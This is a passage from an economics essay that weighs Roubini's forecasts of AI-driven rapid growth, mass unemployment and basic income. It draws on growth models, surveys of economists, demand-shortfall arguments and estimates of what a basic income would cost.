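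Participation among people aged 25 to 54 is a better measure than the overall rate, because most of them have finished their education and few have retired. Their participation rate was between 83 and 84 percent for most of 2024 and 2025, and apart from a brief dip in 2020 it has not been below 80 percent since the mid-1980s. If it fell below 80 percent while the economy was growing strongly, that would be a serious sign that people were giving up on finding work. A rate that stayed near 84 percent while companies handed large parts of their work to AI would count against Roubini's prediction.

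The labor share would test his claim about income. It has drifted down since around 2000, so another small decline would be weak evidence. The economists in Karger's survey in effect predicted that it would fall by about 2 percentage points every five years in the rapid scenario. A fall of 5 points by 2031 would be much faster and would suggest that the owners of AI were taking most of the gains.

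AI's effect on jobs may be easier to see around recessions than in good years. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all the routine jobs the United States has lost since the 1980s disappeared around recessions. Employers put off reorganizing while business is good, then cut staff in a slump and decide afterwards whom they still need. Suppose an insurer lays off 100 claims handlers in a recession. If it rehires 90 of them when business recovers, AI has probably changed little, but if it rehires 20 and handles as many claims as before, AI has probably taken over the work. Researchers could compare occupations more and less exposed to AI after the same recession, which would largely separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates.

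It will also matter whether the shortage of jobs spreads. So far it has mostly affected beginners in the United States and small firms in Denmark. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'It's not going away'* that Brynjolfsson now runs a live dashboard of the American payroll data with Nela Richardson of ADP. A gap among experienced workers should therefore become visible within months. If people who are 23 today have caught up with their peers by 2031, when they will be 28, AI will have delayed their careers without ending them.

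For Roubini's prediction to come true, employment would have to fall in physical work and care, not just in offices, even if office hiring collapsed. There is no sign yet that AI is reducing employment in physical work or care.

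## Could economic growth reach 10 percent a year?

Roubini would respond to mass unemployment by taxing the winners, and slow growth would leave much less to tax. If the economy grows by 10 percent in a year, a government can raise payments a lot while the people funding them still end up richer, but with 2 percent growth, most of the money has to come out of existing incomes. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that very fast growth would give governments options "that are unimaginable today". He was discussing the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's research institute published. In the model's fastest scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would fully compensate people in management, professional, sales and office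 jobs for their losses, and the rest of the economy would still be over 20 percent better off than without AI.

### How large would the economy become?

If US growth rose linearly from 2 percent now to 4 percent in 2030, then to 6 percent in 2040 and 10 percent in 2050, the economy would be about four times its present size by 2050. The table compares this path with slower ones, including two in which growth stops rising partway.

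| Growth from 2026 | Size in 2040 (2026 = 1) | Size in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 2 percent | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Steady 2.5 percent | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Steady 3.5 percent | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Roubini's path, but stuck at 4 percent from 2030 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Roubini's path, but stuck at 6 percent from 2040 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Roubini's full path | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Reaching the full 10 percent matters less by 2050 than one might expect, because the economy would still more than triple if growth rose to 6 percent and stayed there. The difference would become large after 2050, when another ten years of growth would multiply output by 2.6 at 10 percent and by 1.8 at 6 percent.

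On Roubini's full path, more than two thirds of the extra output comes in the 2040s, so a government that had to support millions of displaced workers in 2038 would have an economy only modestly larger than it would with 3.5 percent growth.

### Has any country grown that fast?

*AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) reports that growth per person in the United States has stayed close to 2 percent a year for 150 years. Total output, which Roubini's figures describe, has grown by a little over 3 percent a year since 1870 because the population grew too. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that period without lifting the long-run rate. The economy grew by more than 10 percent in a few years, when it was recovering from the Depression in the mid-1930s and when it mobilized for war from 1941 to 1943. But the last ten-year period with average growth above 3.5 percent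 was 1992 to 2001, according to Karger and colleagues.

Japan's economy grew by more than 9 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and China's grew by about 10 percent a year from 1980 to 2010, by official figures. So a country can build factories, roads and power stations fast enough for such growth. But both countries started far behind the richest ones, so they could buy or copy existing machines and move millions of people from farms to factories. The United States has no richer country to copy, so to grow by 10 percent a year, it would need AI to supply new methods as fast as China imported existing ones.

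Some of the economists in Karger's survey doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That is a good reason for caution, but it isn't decisive, because sustained growth of 2 percent per person was also unprecedented before about 1800, and no economy has yet had machines that can do most human work.

### Where growth comes from

Economists usually divide growth into three parts. People can work more hours, companies can use more capital (machines, buildings and software), or the same hours and capital can produce more. The last part is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which covers better technology and better organization. The standard formula is:

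growth of output = labor share × growth of labor + capital share × growth of capital + growth of TFP

In an ordinary year, labor might earn 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent. If hours grow by 0.5 percent, capital by 2.5 percent and total factor productivity by 1 percent, output grows by 0.3 + 1 + 1 = 2.3 percent.

Suppose output grows by 10 percent while hours stay the same. If capital also grows by 10 percent, it contributes 4 points and TFP has to supply the other 6. That is about three times the TFP growth of the decades after the Second World War, which Karger and colleagues put at around 2 percent a year. They note that the computer boom of the late 1990s added only 0.6 points.

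But if machines do nearly all the work and capital earns 90 percent of income, the same 10 percent growth in capital adds 9 percentage points to economic growth, and TFP has to supply only 1. A shortage of workers then no longer holds growth back, because owners can buy more machines to do the work. A farmer who buys a second tractor today gains little without a second driver, but if tractors drive themselves, two plow twice as much land as one, and the farmer can use the profit to buy a third.

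Growth of 10 percent a year would also require much more investment. The American economy has roughly $3 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, and perhaps 5 percent of that capital wears out each year. To replace what wears out and expand the capital stock by 10 percent, Americans would have to invest about 45 cents of every dollar produced. They now invest about 20 cents, while China invested more than 40 during its fastest years of growth. The share would be smaller if machines became much cheaper or more productive. In Korinek's fastest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent above its path without AI. The gain falls to 21 percent if capital is hard to add, and rises to 43 percent if investors supply as much as companies want at the usual return.

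### The case for explosive growth

AI could also speed up research, which is the main reason some researchers expect growth well above 10 percent. Everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a tractor. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can produce about twice as much with its existing knowledge. But it also has twice as many people looking for better methods, so output should eventually more than double.

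Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who were then at Epoch AI, reviewed this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). For most of history, richer societies had more children, and more people produced more ideas. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because a company that earns more can immediately buy more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether this could raise growth about tenfold, to around 30 percent a year. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence is unwarranted. Epoch AI later built a similar argument into a model that links investment in computing to automation and output. Erdil and Besiroglu later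 founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they now have a commercial interest in the idea.

Roubini's 10 percent is moderate by the standards of this literature. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. If machines could do all work, including research and building more machines, growth of 10 percent would be easier to explain than growth that stayed at 3 percent.

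### Weak links

The main objection is that machines may not be able to do all work, and the remaining human tasks would then hold back everything else. Jones calls these tasks weak links. He observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, for example, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

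Suppose a builder employs 100 people and each house takes 100 days of human work, so the company finishes one house a day. Machines then take over 75 days of that work, including the drawings, bricklaying and wiring. The other 25 days are for tasks that only people can do, such as settling the details with buyers and taking responsibility for safety. If the machines are almost free and all 100 people move to the remaining tasks, the company finishes four houses a day. Making the machines a thousand times faster would not raise that number, because the people have no more time.

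Real tasks can often substitute for one another a little. A builder can spend more on drawings and thereby save some time on site. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if tasks have to go together in fixed proportions and rises as it becomes easier to replace one with another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. With two equally important tasks, A and B, output is then

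Y = 1 / (1/A + 1/B)

If A and B are both 10, output is 5. If A rises tenfold to 100, output rises to 9.1. If A becomes infinite, output is 10, so infinite progress on half of all tasks only doubles output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the same idea to explain why a century of automation has not made growth accelerate. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs, so society gains by moving tasks from people to machines. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have missed 87 percent of its later TFP growth. These estimates are shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines took over and when, a step they call "heroic". Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of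 a talk they gave, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

They then simulate the future in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve the way the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until incomes become infinite in about 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so that date is best read as the point where the model no longer describes reality. Before then, according to Bayesian Investor, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, which is faster than Roubini expects. Jones's work therefore supports Roubini's critics less than it first appears to. Roubini's path falls between the two simulations, and which one is more realistic depends on whether machines come to do plumbing and nursing as quickly as they came to do arithmetic.

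Even with weak links, the economy could also grow a great deal by 2050. The building company quadrupled its output when machines took over three quarters of the work, and Roubini's path requires an economy four times as large. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents human checking as the final weak link, which would block runaway growth even if AI did 99 percent of the work. But if only 1 day of work in 100 still needed a person, the builder could finish up to 100 houses a day, so a bottleneck of that size would rule out infinite growth but still allow several decades at 10 percent.

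It is harder to see how growth would continue at 10 percent once machines had taken over the easier tasks, because the human work needed for each house would have to keep shrinking by about 9 percent a year. Faster automation may solve this. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks, provided that machines take over tasks quickly enough. Korinek, a coauthor of that model, found in his work with Jones that faster research adds well under 1 percent to productivity by 2030, because experiments still depend on physical work. The results differ partly because the gains from research accumulate slowly and Korinek's scenarios end in 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to those scenarios, reports that more than one reviewer thought the scenarios underestimate how much AI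 could accelerate technological progress.

Daron Acemoglu gets a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of work that AI will affect within ten years by the cost it saves on that work. With about 4.6 percent of work affected and savings of about 14 percent, he estimates that total factor productivity rises by roughly 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year.

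Acemoglu's method is sound for small changes, but its result depends almost entirely on its inputs, and his describe the AI of a few years ago. His estimate also covers ten years, so it counts more against Roubini's forecast of 4 percent growth in 2030 than against the 10 percent he forecasts for 2050. The same applies to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a reading of Jones's essay. If the effects stayed modest until 2046, Roubini's forecasts for 2030 and 2040 would be wrong, but fast growth could still come later.

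### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues report that official and private forecasters typically expect US growth of 2 percent a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. The median economist in their survey forecast 2.5 percent. Goldman Sachs puts the economy's potential growth in the early 2030s at 2.3 percent, according to Roytburg and Lichtenberg.

In the survey's rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists' median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5 percent. Their 80 percent range was 1 to 7 percent, all of it below Roubini's figure. At 3.5 percent growth, GDP would be $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter more than the $43.7 trillion they expected overall. Roubini's growth path would bring it to about $95 trillion in the same prices. The survey's abstract gives "around 4%" for this scenario because it covers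 all the experts, not just the economists.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the models of full automation. The rapid scenario includes robots that do household tasks faster and more reliably than people, and factories that run without workers, two decades before 2050, which would give companies plenty of time to build more of them. Some economists said they were cautious because of an aging population, trade wars, other conflicts and climate change. Those could easily reduce growth by a percentage point, but are unlikely to reduce it by six. Others expected bottlenecks in energy, chips and construction, which is a stronger reason for caution.

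At the other end, respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs. A few thought US GDP might stop being a meaningful measure and wondered whether it would count production in outer space.

The economists probably underestimate growth in the rapid scenario, but their doubts about whether that scenario will happen, especially for robots, are reasonable. Growth of 10 percent by 2050 is possible, but it requires nearly everything to go right: capable robots, enormous investment and very few tasks left that only people can do. If AI keeps improving quickly, 3 to 7 percent seems a better central guess, which would still be extraordinary for a rich country.

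### Is AI raising growth yet?

In January 2026, Roubini said that productivity was already accelerating and that technology would supply about half of the 4 percent growth he expects by 2030, according to Bloomberg Government. Growth figures alone cannot show whether he is right, because data center construction adds to GDP even if AI makes nobody more productive. Imported equipment does not count, so a $100 million data center that includes $70 million of imported chips adds only $30 million to American GDP.

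AI's effect on productivity depends on how much work people do with it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks, and that people used it in about a tenth of the cases where it could help. That amounts to 1.4 percent of all work. Based on field trials, they assume that AI makes such work roughly 35 to 57 percent more productive, which implies that it has raised output by less than 1 percent. Their estimate relies on data from late 2025 and is probably a little low. In their fastest scenario, the share of work done with AI rises to 30 percent by 2030.

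Any large effects are still ahead. Slow growth in 2026, like the healthy job market, is weak evidence about 2050. A better test is whether growth gets close to 4 percent by 2030 and stays there after the construction boom ends. If growth is still about 2 percent while companies hand much of their office work to AI, then the weak links are holding it back a lot.

### Can fast growth and 80 percent unemployment go together?

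Roubini treats 10 percent growth and 80 percent unemployment as two results of the same technology. Korinek and colleagues offer the closest thing to a test of this, since they calculate both for each scenario:

| | Growth | Unemployment | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, 2030, modest change | 2.4% | 3.9% | 59% |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2030, substantial change | 5.4% | 4.6% | 56% |
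| Korinek and colleagues, 2030, extreme change | 15.4% | 11.9% | 45% |
| Roubini, 2050 | 10% | 80% | not stated |

In the extreme scenario, the economy grows 1.5 times as fast as Roubini predicts, with about a seventh of the unemployment he predicts. Growth and unemployment rise together across the three scenarios because more automation causes both. In the extreme scenario, most of the people who lose office jobs are still out of work in 2030. But wages for non-office work are 34 percent higher than they would have been without AI, so human work has not lost its value.

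The comparison is not quite fair to Roubini, because Korinek's model leaves out advances in robotics and so always leaves jobs on building sites and in hospital wards for people to move into. Some reviewers also thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Still, one variation of that scenario bears directly on his claim, because it shows that the same AI raises GDP less when more people are left unemployed. When wages in office jobs adjust at once, unemployment is 3.1 percent and GDP is 37 percent above its path without AI. When those wages hardly adjust, unemployment is 15.2 percent and GDP is only 29 percent above that path.

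The building company shows why. Machines did three quarters of the work, and output rose fourfold because everyone moved to the remaining quarter. If the company had instead dismissed the 75 people whose work the machines did, it would have saved on wages, but the other 25 would still have finished only one house a day. To finish four houses a day with only 20 people, it would need machines to do 95 of the 100 days of work on each house.

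Roubini's forecast has the same proportions. The economy would be four times as large with about a fifth as many people working, so each worker would have to produce about 20 times as much as today. Both predictions can come true only if almost no weak links remain.

The growth formula leads to the same conclusion. If employment fell by 80 percent over ten years, or about 15 percent a year, while labor still earned 45 percent of income, the decline would subtract nearly 7 points from annual growth. Capital and TFP would then have to contribute 17 points for growth to reach 10 percent. If labor earned only 5 percent of income, the loss would be less than 1 point. Mass unemployment is therefore compatible with rapid growth when human work has become almost worthless, but it greatly reduces growth while that work is still valuable. Some economists in Karger's survey similarly warned that large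 numbers of people leaving the workforce would probably reduce GDP.

A lack of buyers could also limit growth. Companies build factories because they expect customers, and a firm with a warehouse full of unsold shoes from its first robot factory will not build a second, however cheaply it could do so. In principle, the owners of the machines could buy all the output, since everything a company sells becomes income for somebody, and they could spend much of that income on more machines instead of consumer goods. An economy that invests 45 percent of its output in new machines needs consumers for only the other 55 percent, and governments buy part of that. Korinek's model cannot show how serious a shortage of buyers would be, because it leaves out how job losses reduce spending and so cause more job losses.

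Roubini has warned of such a shortage of demand since 2014. In July, according to Ma, he described growth reaching 10 percent and the government then taxing the winners. If he is right about demand, governments would have to start large transfers earlier, while growth was still 4 or 6 percent and the money was harder to find.

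## Would mass job loss force governments to redistribute?

In February 2026, Roubini gave two reasons why governments will have to redistribute. Without redistribution, he said, there will be too little demand, because a rich person "cannot eat more than three times a day", and sooner or later there will be a revolution. If he is right about either, the winners will have to share their gains, even if they would rather not, to keep their customers or to prevent a revolution.

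### Who would buy what the machines make?

In *The AI Threat*, Roubini retells a conversation that he admits may never have happened. Henry Ford asks the union leader Walter Reuther how robots will pay their union dues, and Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy his cars. Martin Ford, a writer on automation, argues likewise that wage earners are also companies' customers, so an economy that automates most jobs must eventually decline. Roubini credits the idea to Karl Marx, who wrote in *Capital Vol. III Part V* that the ultimate reason for all real crises is "the poverty and restricted consumption of the masses". Marx was not consistent about this, since elsewhere in *Capital* he pointed out that wages usually rise just before a crisis.

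In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the steps with an imaginary island, where a hundred workers catch fish and pick coconuts using nets and ladders owned by ten other people. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that work by themselves, the fishers move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper and the workers may be better off. Then someone invents a coconut-picking machine, and the workers have no other work to move to. The machines could now produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the workers have no money and the owners want only 200.

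Imas also gives a version with numbers. Before AI, workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. On average, people spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 cents of each dollar. They also spend a baseline of 38 whatever their income. If companies produce only what people buy, then

output = baseline spending / (1 − share of income spent) = 38 / 0.38 = 100

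AI then cuts the workers' share of income to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. People spend only 23.5 cents of each dollar of income, and lower prices raise baseline spending slightly, from 38 to 40. Output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52, although the machines could produce far more than before. The outcome depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. If baseline spending instead doubled from 38 to 76, output would be 99, almost the same as before AI.

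*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies would keep replacing workers even if they knew they were firing their own customers. Suppose ten companies depend on the same group of workers as customers. One of them replaces a worker who earns $100 a day with a machine that costs $30, and saves $70. The worker makes up $30 of the lost wage elsewhere and would have spent half of the other $70 on the ten companies' products. Their combined sales fall by $35, but the company that fired her loses only $3.50 of that, and its rivals lose the rest. With these proportions and many competitors, companies automate twice as much as would be best for their combined profits. An agreement to hold back would not last, because each company gains by automating no matter what the others do.

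Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a basic income would raise living standards but leave this incentive unchanged, and that only a tax on automation would correct it. Their reasoning also weakens Roubini's suggestion that the winners need redistribution for their own sake. Even if a company benefits when people have money to spend, it benefits most when other companies pay the tax. Owners could therefore lobby against redistribution even if it would make them all better off.

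### Could the economy run for the few?

The usual reply is that owners whose basic needs are met will spend their money on other things, such as yachts, rockets, public monuments or more data centers. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that AI companies can't take in billions unless somebody is buying, so prices will fall until the output sells. Lower prices also make people's savings worth more, which encourages them to spend.

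This is a good reason to doubt that companies could make enormous profits without customers, but it doesn't show that the customers would include the people who lost their jobs. Robots could build yachts for a few thousand families, who would pay for them with the profits from selling one another energy and computing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy that grows fast by the usual measures while less and less of its output meets human needs. American consumers now account for around 70 percent of spending in the economy, but no economic law keeps that share from falling.

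Much of the dispute depends on investment. In the simple version of Imas's model, money that owners don't spend disappears. In a fuller version, they can invest it. To keep output at 100 after wages collapse, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent, which Imas considers unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. Otherwise, output falls to about 37.

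But the 10 percent growth Roubini expects would require investment of roughly 45 percent of output, which would solve most of the demand problem. He therefore can't easily cite a lack of demand as the reason to redistribute the gains from that growth.

Central banks can also support demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend everything they earn and owners like to accumulate wealth. Automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and raises what the economy could produce by 10 percent. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output ends up about 7 percent lower than before automation, because income has moved to people who save more of it. If the central bank maintains full employment, output booms, and workers consume less at first but eventually more than they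 did before automation.

Fornaro and Wolf see two limits to this. Keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can hardly deliver. Roubini's forecast makes the second problem less likely. He said in February that growth of 3 or 4 percent would require a real interest rate of at least 3 percent, which would leave central banks plenty of room to cut.

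The demand argument works best for a sudden shock. In February 2026, a scenario from the investment newsletter Citrini Research spread widely online. As Fortune (2026) describes it, AI displaces office workers so quickly that unemployment passes 10 percent by 2028, the stock market falls by 38 percent and well-paid borrowers can't repay their mortgages. Citrini used the term "ghost GDP" for output that never reaches ordinary consumers. Something like this could happen if wages fell within a few years, companies put off investing because they expected poor sales, and interest rates were already near zero. Roubini instead expects an investment boom first and job losses spread over two decades.

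Even a severe slump would only require governments to support spending until the economy recovered. They could do that with temporary checks, public works or the subsidies for employers that Fornaro and Wolf recommend. Imas thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy, partly because political pressure would produce more social insurance first. That may be true, but governments would then be responding to voters rather than to a shortage of customers.

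### Would the jobless revolt?

Governments have made concessions to angry crowds before. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elites of 19th-century Europe gave poor people the vote because they feared revolution, even though they could expect higher taxes as a result. Introducing electoral reform in 1831, the British prime minister Earl Grey told Parliament, "The Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution".

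In their model, the poor gain from a revolution if

μ × H / λ > h

where H is average wealth, μ (mu) the fraction of wealth that survives the revolution, λ (lambda) the share of people who are poor and h what each poor person has now. Suppose average wealth is $40,000 and 80 percent of people are poor, with $10,000 each. If the poor seized everything and nothing were destroyed, each would have $50,000. They gain as long as more than a fifth of the wealth survives. In Roubini's 2050, average wealth would be far higher and many people might have almost nothing, so even a very destructive revolution could leave them better off.

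In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite can try to buy the poor off, but the poor have little reason to trust payments that may stop once the unrest ends. Giving them the vote is a more lasting promise because it lets them set taxes themselves. But where the poor are well organized and can threaten revolt often, they can trust the payments to continue, so the elite may never need to give up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

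British inequality eventually fell, but it was still rising almost 40 years after the reform of 1832, which had left about 23 million people without a vote. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, partly because of the First World War.

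Other researchers doubt that fear explains so much. Aidt and Franck found that violence helped reformers win the British election of 1831, but that members of Parliament responded to petitions, meetings and peaceful demonstrations when they later voted on the reform bill. A separate study by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy does not consistently reduce inequality after taxes.

Americans can already vote, which strengthens Roubini's case. If 80 percent of the labor force had no job, the typical voter would have no wages to tax and much to gain from taxing other people. These voters could elect a government that redistributes without a revolution.

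The pandemic is the closest recent test. Unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020. Congress, with a Republican president and Senate, had already approved checks of up to $1,200 for most adults, and two more rounds followed. So American politicians of both parties will hand out cash in an emergency. But the checks stopped in 2021 as people went back to work, much like the temporary payments in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Permanent job loss would keep up the pressure on governments, so a large and lasting rise in redistribution seems more likely than not if Roubini is right about jobs.

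### What if the state no longer needs its citizens?

The main objection is that people whose labor nobody needs may also lose the power to make demands. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have depended on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Governments built schools partly because they wanted skilled workers, and extended political rights partly because they wanted willing soldiers. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do most of the work, a government loses much less by neglecting its citizens.

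Ordinary protest would also lose force, because people without jobs can't stop services by striking, as train drivers can. Revolt may become harder too. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that any revolution succeeds, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict unrest and to replace police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If they are right, a revolt by the jobless could have no chance of succeeding, however strong their reasons for it.

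Kulveit and colleagues point to a precedent in "rentier states", which live on income from resources such as oil. Rulers who don't need to tax their people have less reason to listen to them, and can use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made the ruling family very rich while much of the population stayed poor.

Other oil states, such as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, have long shared a good deal of their wealth with citizens through public jobs, cheap energy and free health care. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in new spending but did not offer an elected parliament. The Gulf states give much less to the millions of foreigners who do much of the work there. These examples suggest that a government can support people without needing their labor, but that it then chooses who gets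 the money and on what terms.

Norway's history suggests that the order of events matters. It was a democracy with strong unions long before it found oil in 1969, and its government saved much of the oil money in a public fund. The United States would also have elections and courts in place before the wealth from AI arrived. American pensioners are further evidence that votes can be enough. Most no longer work and can't threaten to strike, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut Social Security.

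Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less as officials rely on AI to write and interpret laws and AI companies use their wealth to shape public opinion. This is speculative, but the danger would grow with time. The paper *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their reasons to do so. On Roubini's inverted J-curve, workers would have the most bargaining power during the hiring boom of the next few years, when they feel the least need for a basic income. By the 2040s, they would need one badly, but their votes would be their only means of getting it.

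### Does the United States already have a basic income?

Roubini's claim that "we're already on the way" depends on counting existing benefits as a means-tested UBI. This is more reasonable than the definitions suggest. Suppose everyone receives $1,000 a month and pays a tax of 50 cents on each dollar of the first $2,000 they earn. A woman who earns $1,000 ends up with $1,500. If she instead receives a $1,000 benefit that shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar she earns, she also ends up with $1,500. A means-tested payment can therefore leave people with the same income as a universal one, if everyone below the limit gets it automatically.

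Under current American benefit rules, a 40-year-old programmer with no children, disability or savings who loses her job to AI could have no regular income within a year, which is the situation a UBI is supposed to prevent. In most states she can collect unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks. After that she may get food stamps worth about $300 a month, but usually for only three months in any three years unless she works or trains for 80 hours a month. Medicaid may cover her medical bills, but it gives her no cash. She is decades too young for a Social Security pension.

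The largest recent change to these programs has moved the country away from a UBI, because Congress made their conditions stricter. A July 2025 law extended the work rule for food stamps to people up to the age of 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. It also requires many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, starting by January 2027. States can have the food stamp rule waived in places where unemployment is above 10 percent, so that rule would probably lapse in the world Roubini predicts.

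### What have governments and voters done?

A few governments have moved toward a UBI. In late 2025 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country with fewer than 50,000 people, began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter. This is a true UBI, though a small one. The money comes from a trust fund set up with the United States and is unrelated to AI. Cook County, which includes Chicago, funded a permanent guaranteed income program in its 2026 budget after a trial that paid $500 a month to 3,250 low-income households. This kind of program pays cash without a work requirement, but only to selected people.

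Britain's investment minister said in early 2026 that the government was weighing a UBI to support workers in industries where AI threatens jobs, according to Ma. A payment limited to those workers would be closer to unemployment insurance than to a UBI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once suggested that governments might guarantee everyone an income, but Ma reports that he has since backed away from the idea.

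Several American states have banned local guaranteed income programs. Arkansas did so in 2023, and Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota followed in 2024. The Texas Supreme Court also blocked a program in Harris County, which includes Houston, in 2024. In Congress, Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman proposed a three-year national trial in 2025. It would enroll 20,000 people and give half of them a monthly payment equal to the local rent of a two-bedroom home. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require companies to report layoffs caused by AI but would not provide income to the people laid off.

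California's vote in November 2026 is the most direct evidence on whether voters would tax the winners. The measure would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of the state's billionaires, mainly to pay for health care. It failed even though only about 200 of the state's 39 million people would have owed the tax. Opponents, including Governor Gavin Newsom, had warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their future taxes. Voters evidently don't support every tax that only other people would pay. But unemployment was near 4 percent at the time, so the result is little evidence of how they would vote if most of them had no work.

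Polls also show that the American public expects job losses but is divided over UBI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In Pew's best-known poll on UBI, from the summer of 2020, 45 percent favored a payment of $1,000 a month for all adults and 54 percent opposed it. About two thirds of adults under 30 were in favor, while nearly three quarters of those over 65 were against. If the younger group keeps its views, a majority could support a UBI by the 2040s even without mass unemployment, but people often change their minds about taxes when they start paying them.

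## Could a basic income be paid for, and would people still work?

Pew's poll asked about a payment of $1,000 a month, the same amount Roubini had in mind in 2022 when he called a UBI impossible. He thought it would cost the government too much and still give people too little. "That's nothing," he told Daniel. The payment comes to $12,000 a year, about three quarters of the official poverty line for someone living alone.

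### What would $1,000 a month cost?

The United States had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, according to Census Bureau data cited in WorldAtlas' *How Many People Are In The US?*. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $4.1 trillion. Joint Economic Committee Republicans' *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026) puts GDP at $33.01 trillion a year, and the faster growth reported in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) implies about $33.06 trillion. The payments would equal 12.4 percent of GDP. Paying only adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, or just under 10 percent.

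Roubini's estimate of 20 percent was too high even when he made it. About 333 million people lived in the United States in 2022, so the payments would have cost $4 trillion, roughly 15 percent of that year's GDP. He may have been using old numbers, since 20 percent would have been right in 2017. The share has fallen further since 2022 because GDP in dollars has grown by more than a quarter. About half of that growth was inflation, which also reduced what $1,000 buys.

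Even a UBI costing 12.4 percent of GDP would use up almost three quarters of federal revenue. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) reports that revenue was $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, or 17.3 percent of GDP. The government already spends more than it collects. According to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), it spent $6.8 trillion and took in $4.8 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026.

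### Gross and net cost

The $4.1 trillion is the gross cost, the total of all the payments. Many households would return some or all of the money in tax, so the net cost, the amount that moves from some households to others, is much smaller.

Suppose the government funds a $12,000 UBI with a 20 percent tax on all other income. An electrician who earns $60,000 pays $12,000 in the new tax, so she breaks even. A part-time cleaner who earns $10,000 pays $2,000, so he gains $10,000. The gross cost of paying them both is $24,000, but only the cleaner's $10,000 has to come from somebody else. It could come from a lawyer who earns $110,000 and pays $22,000, which is $10,000 more than the UBI.

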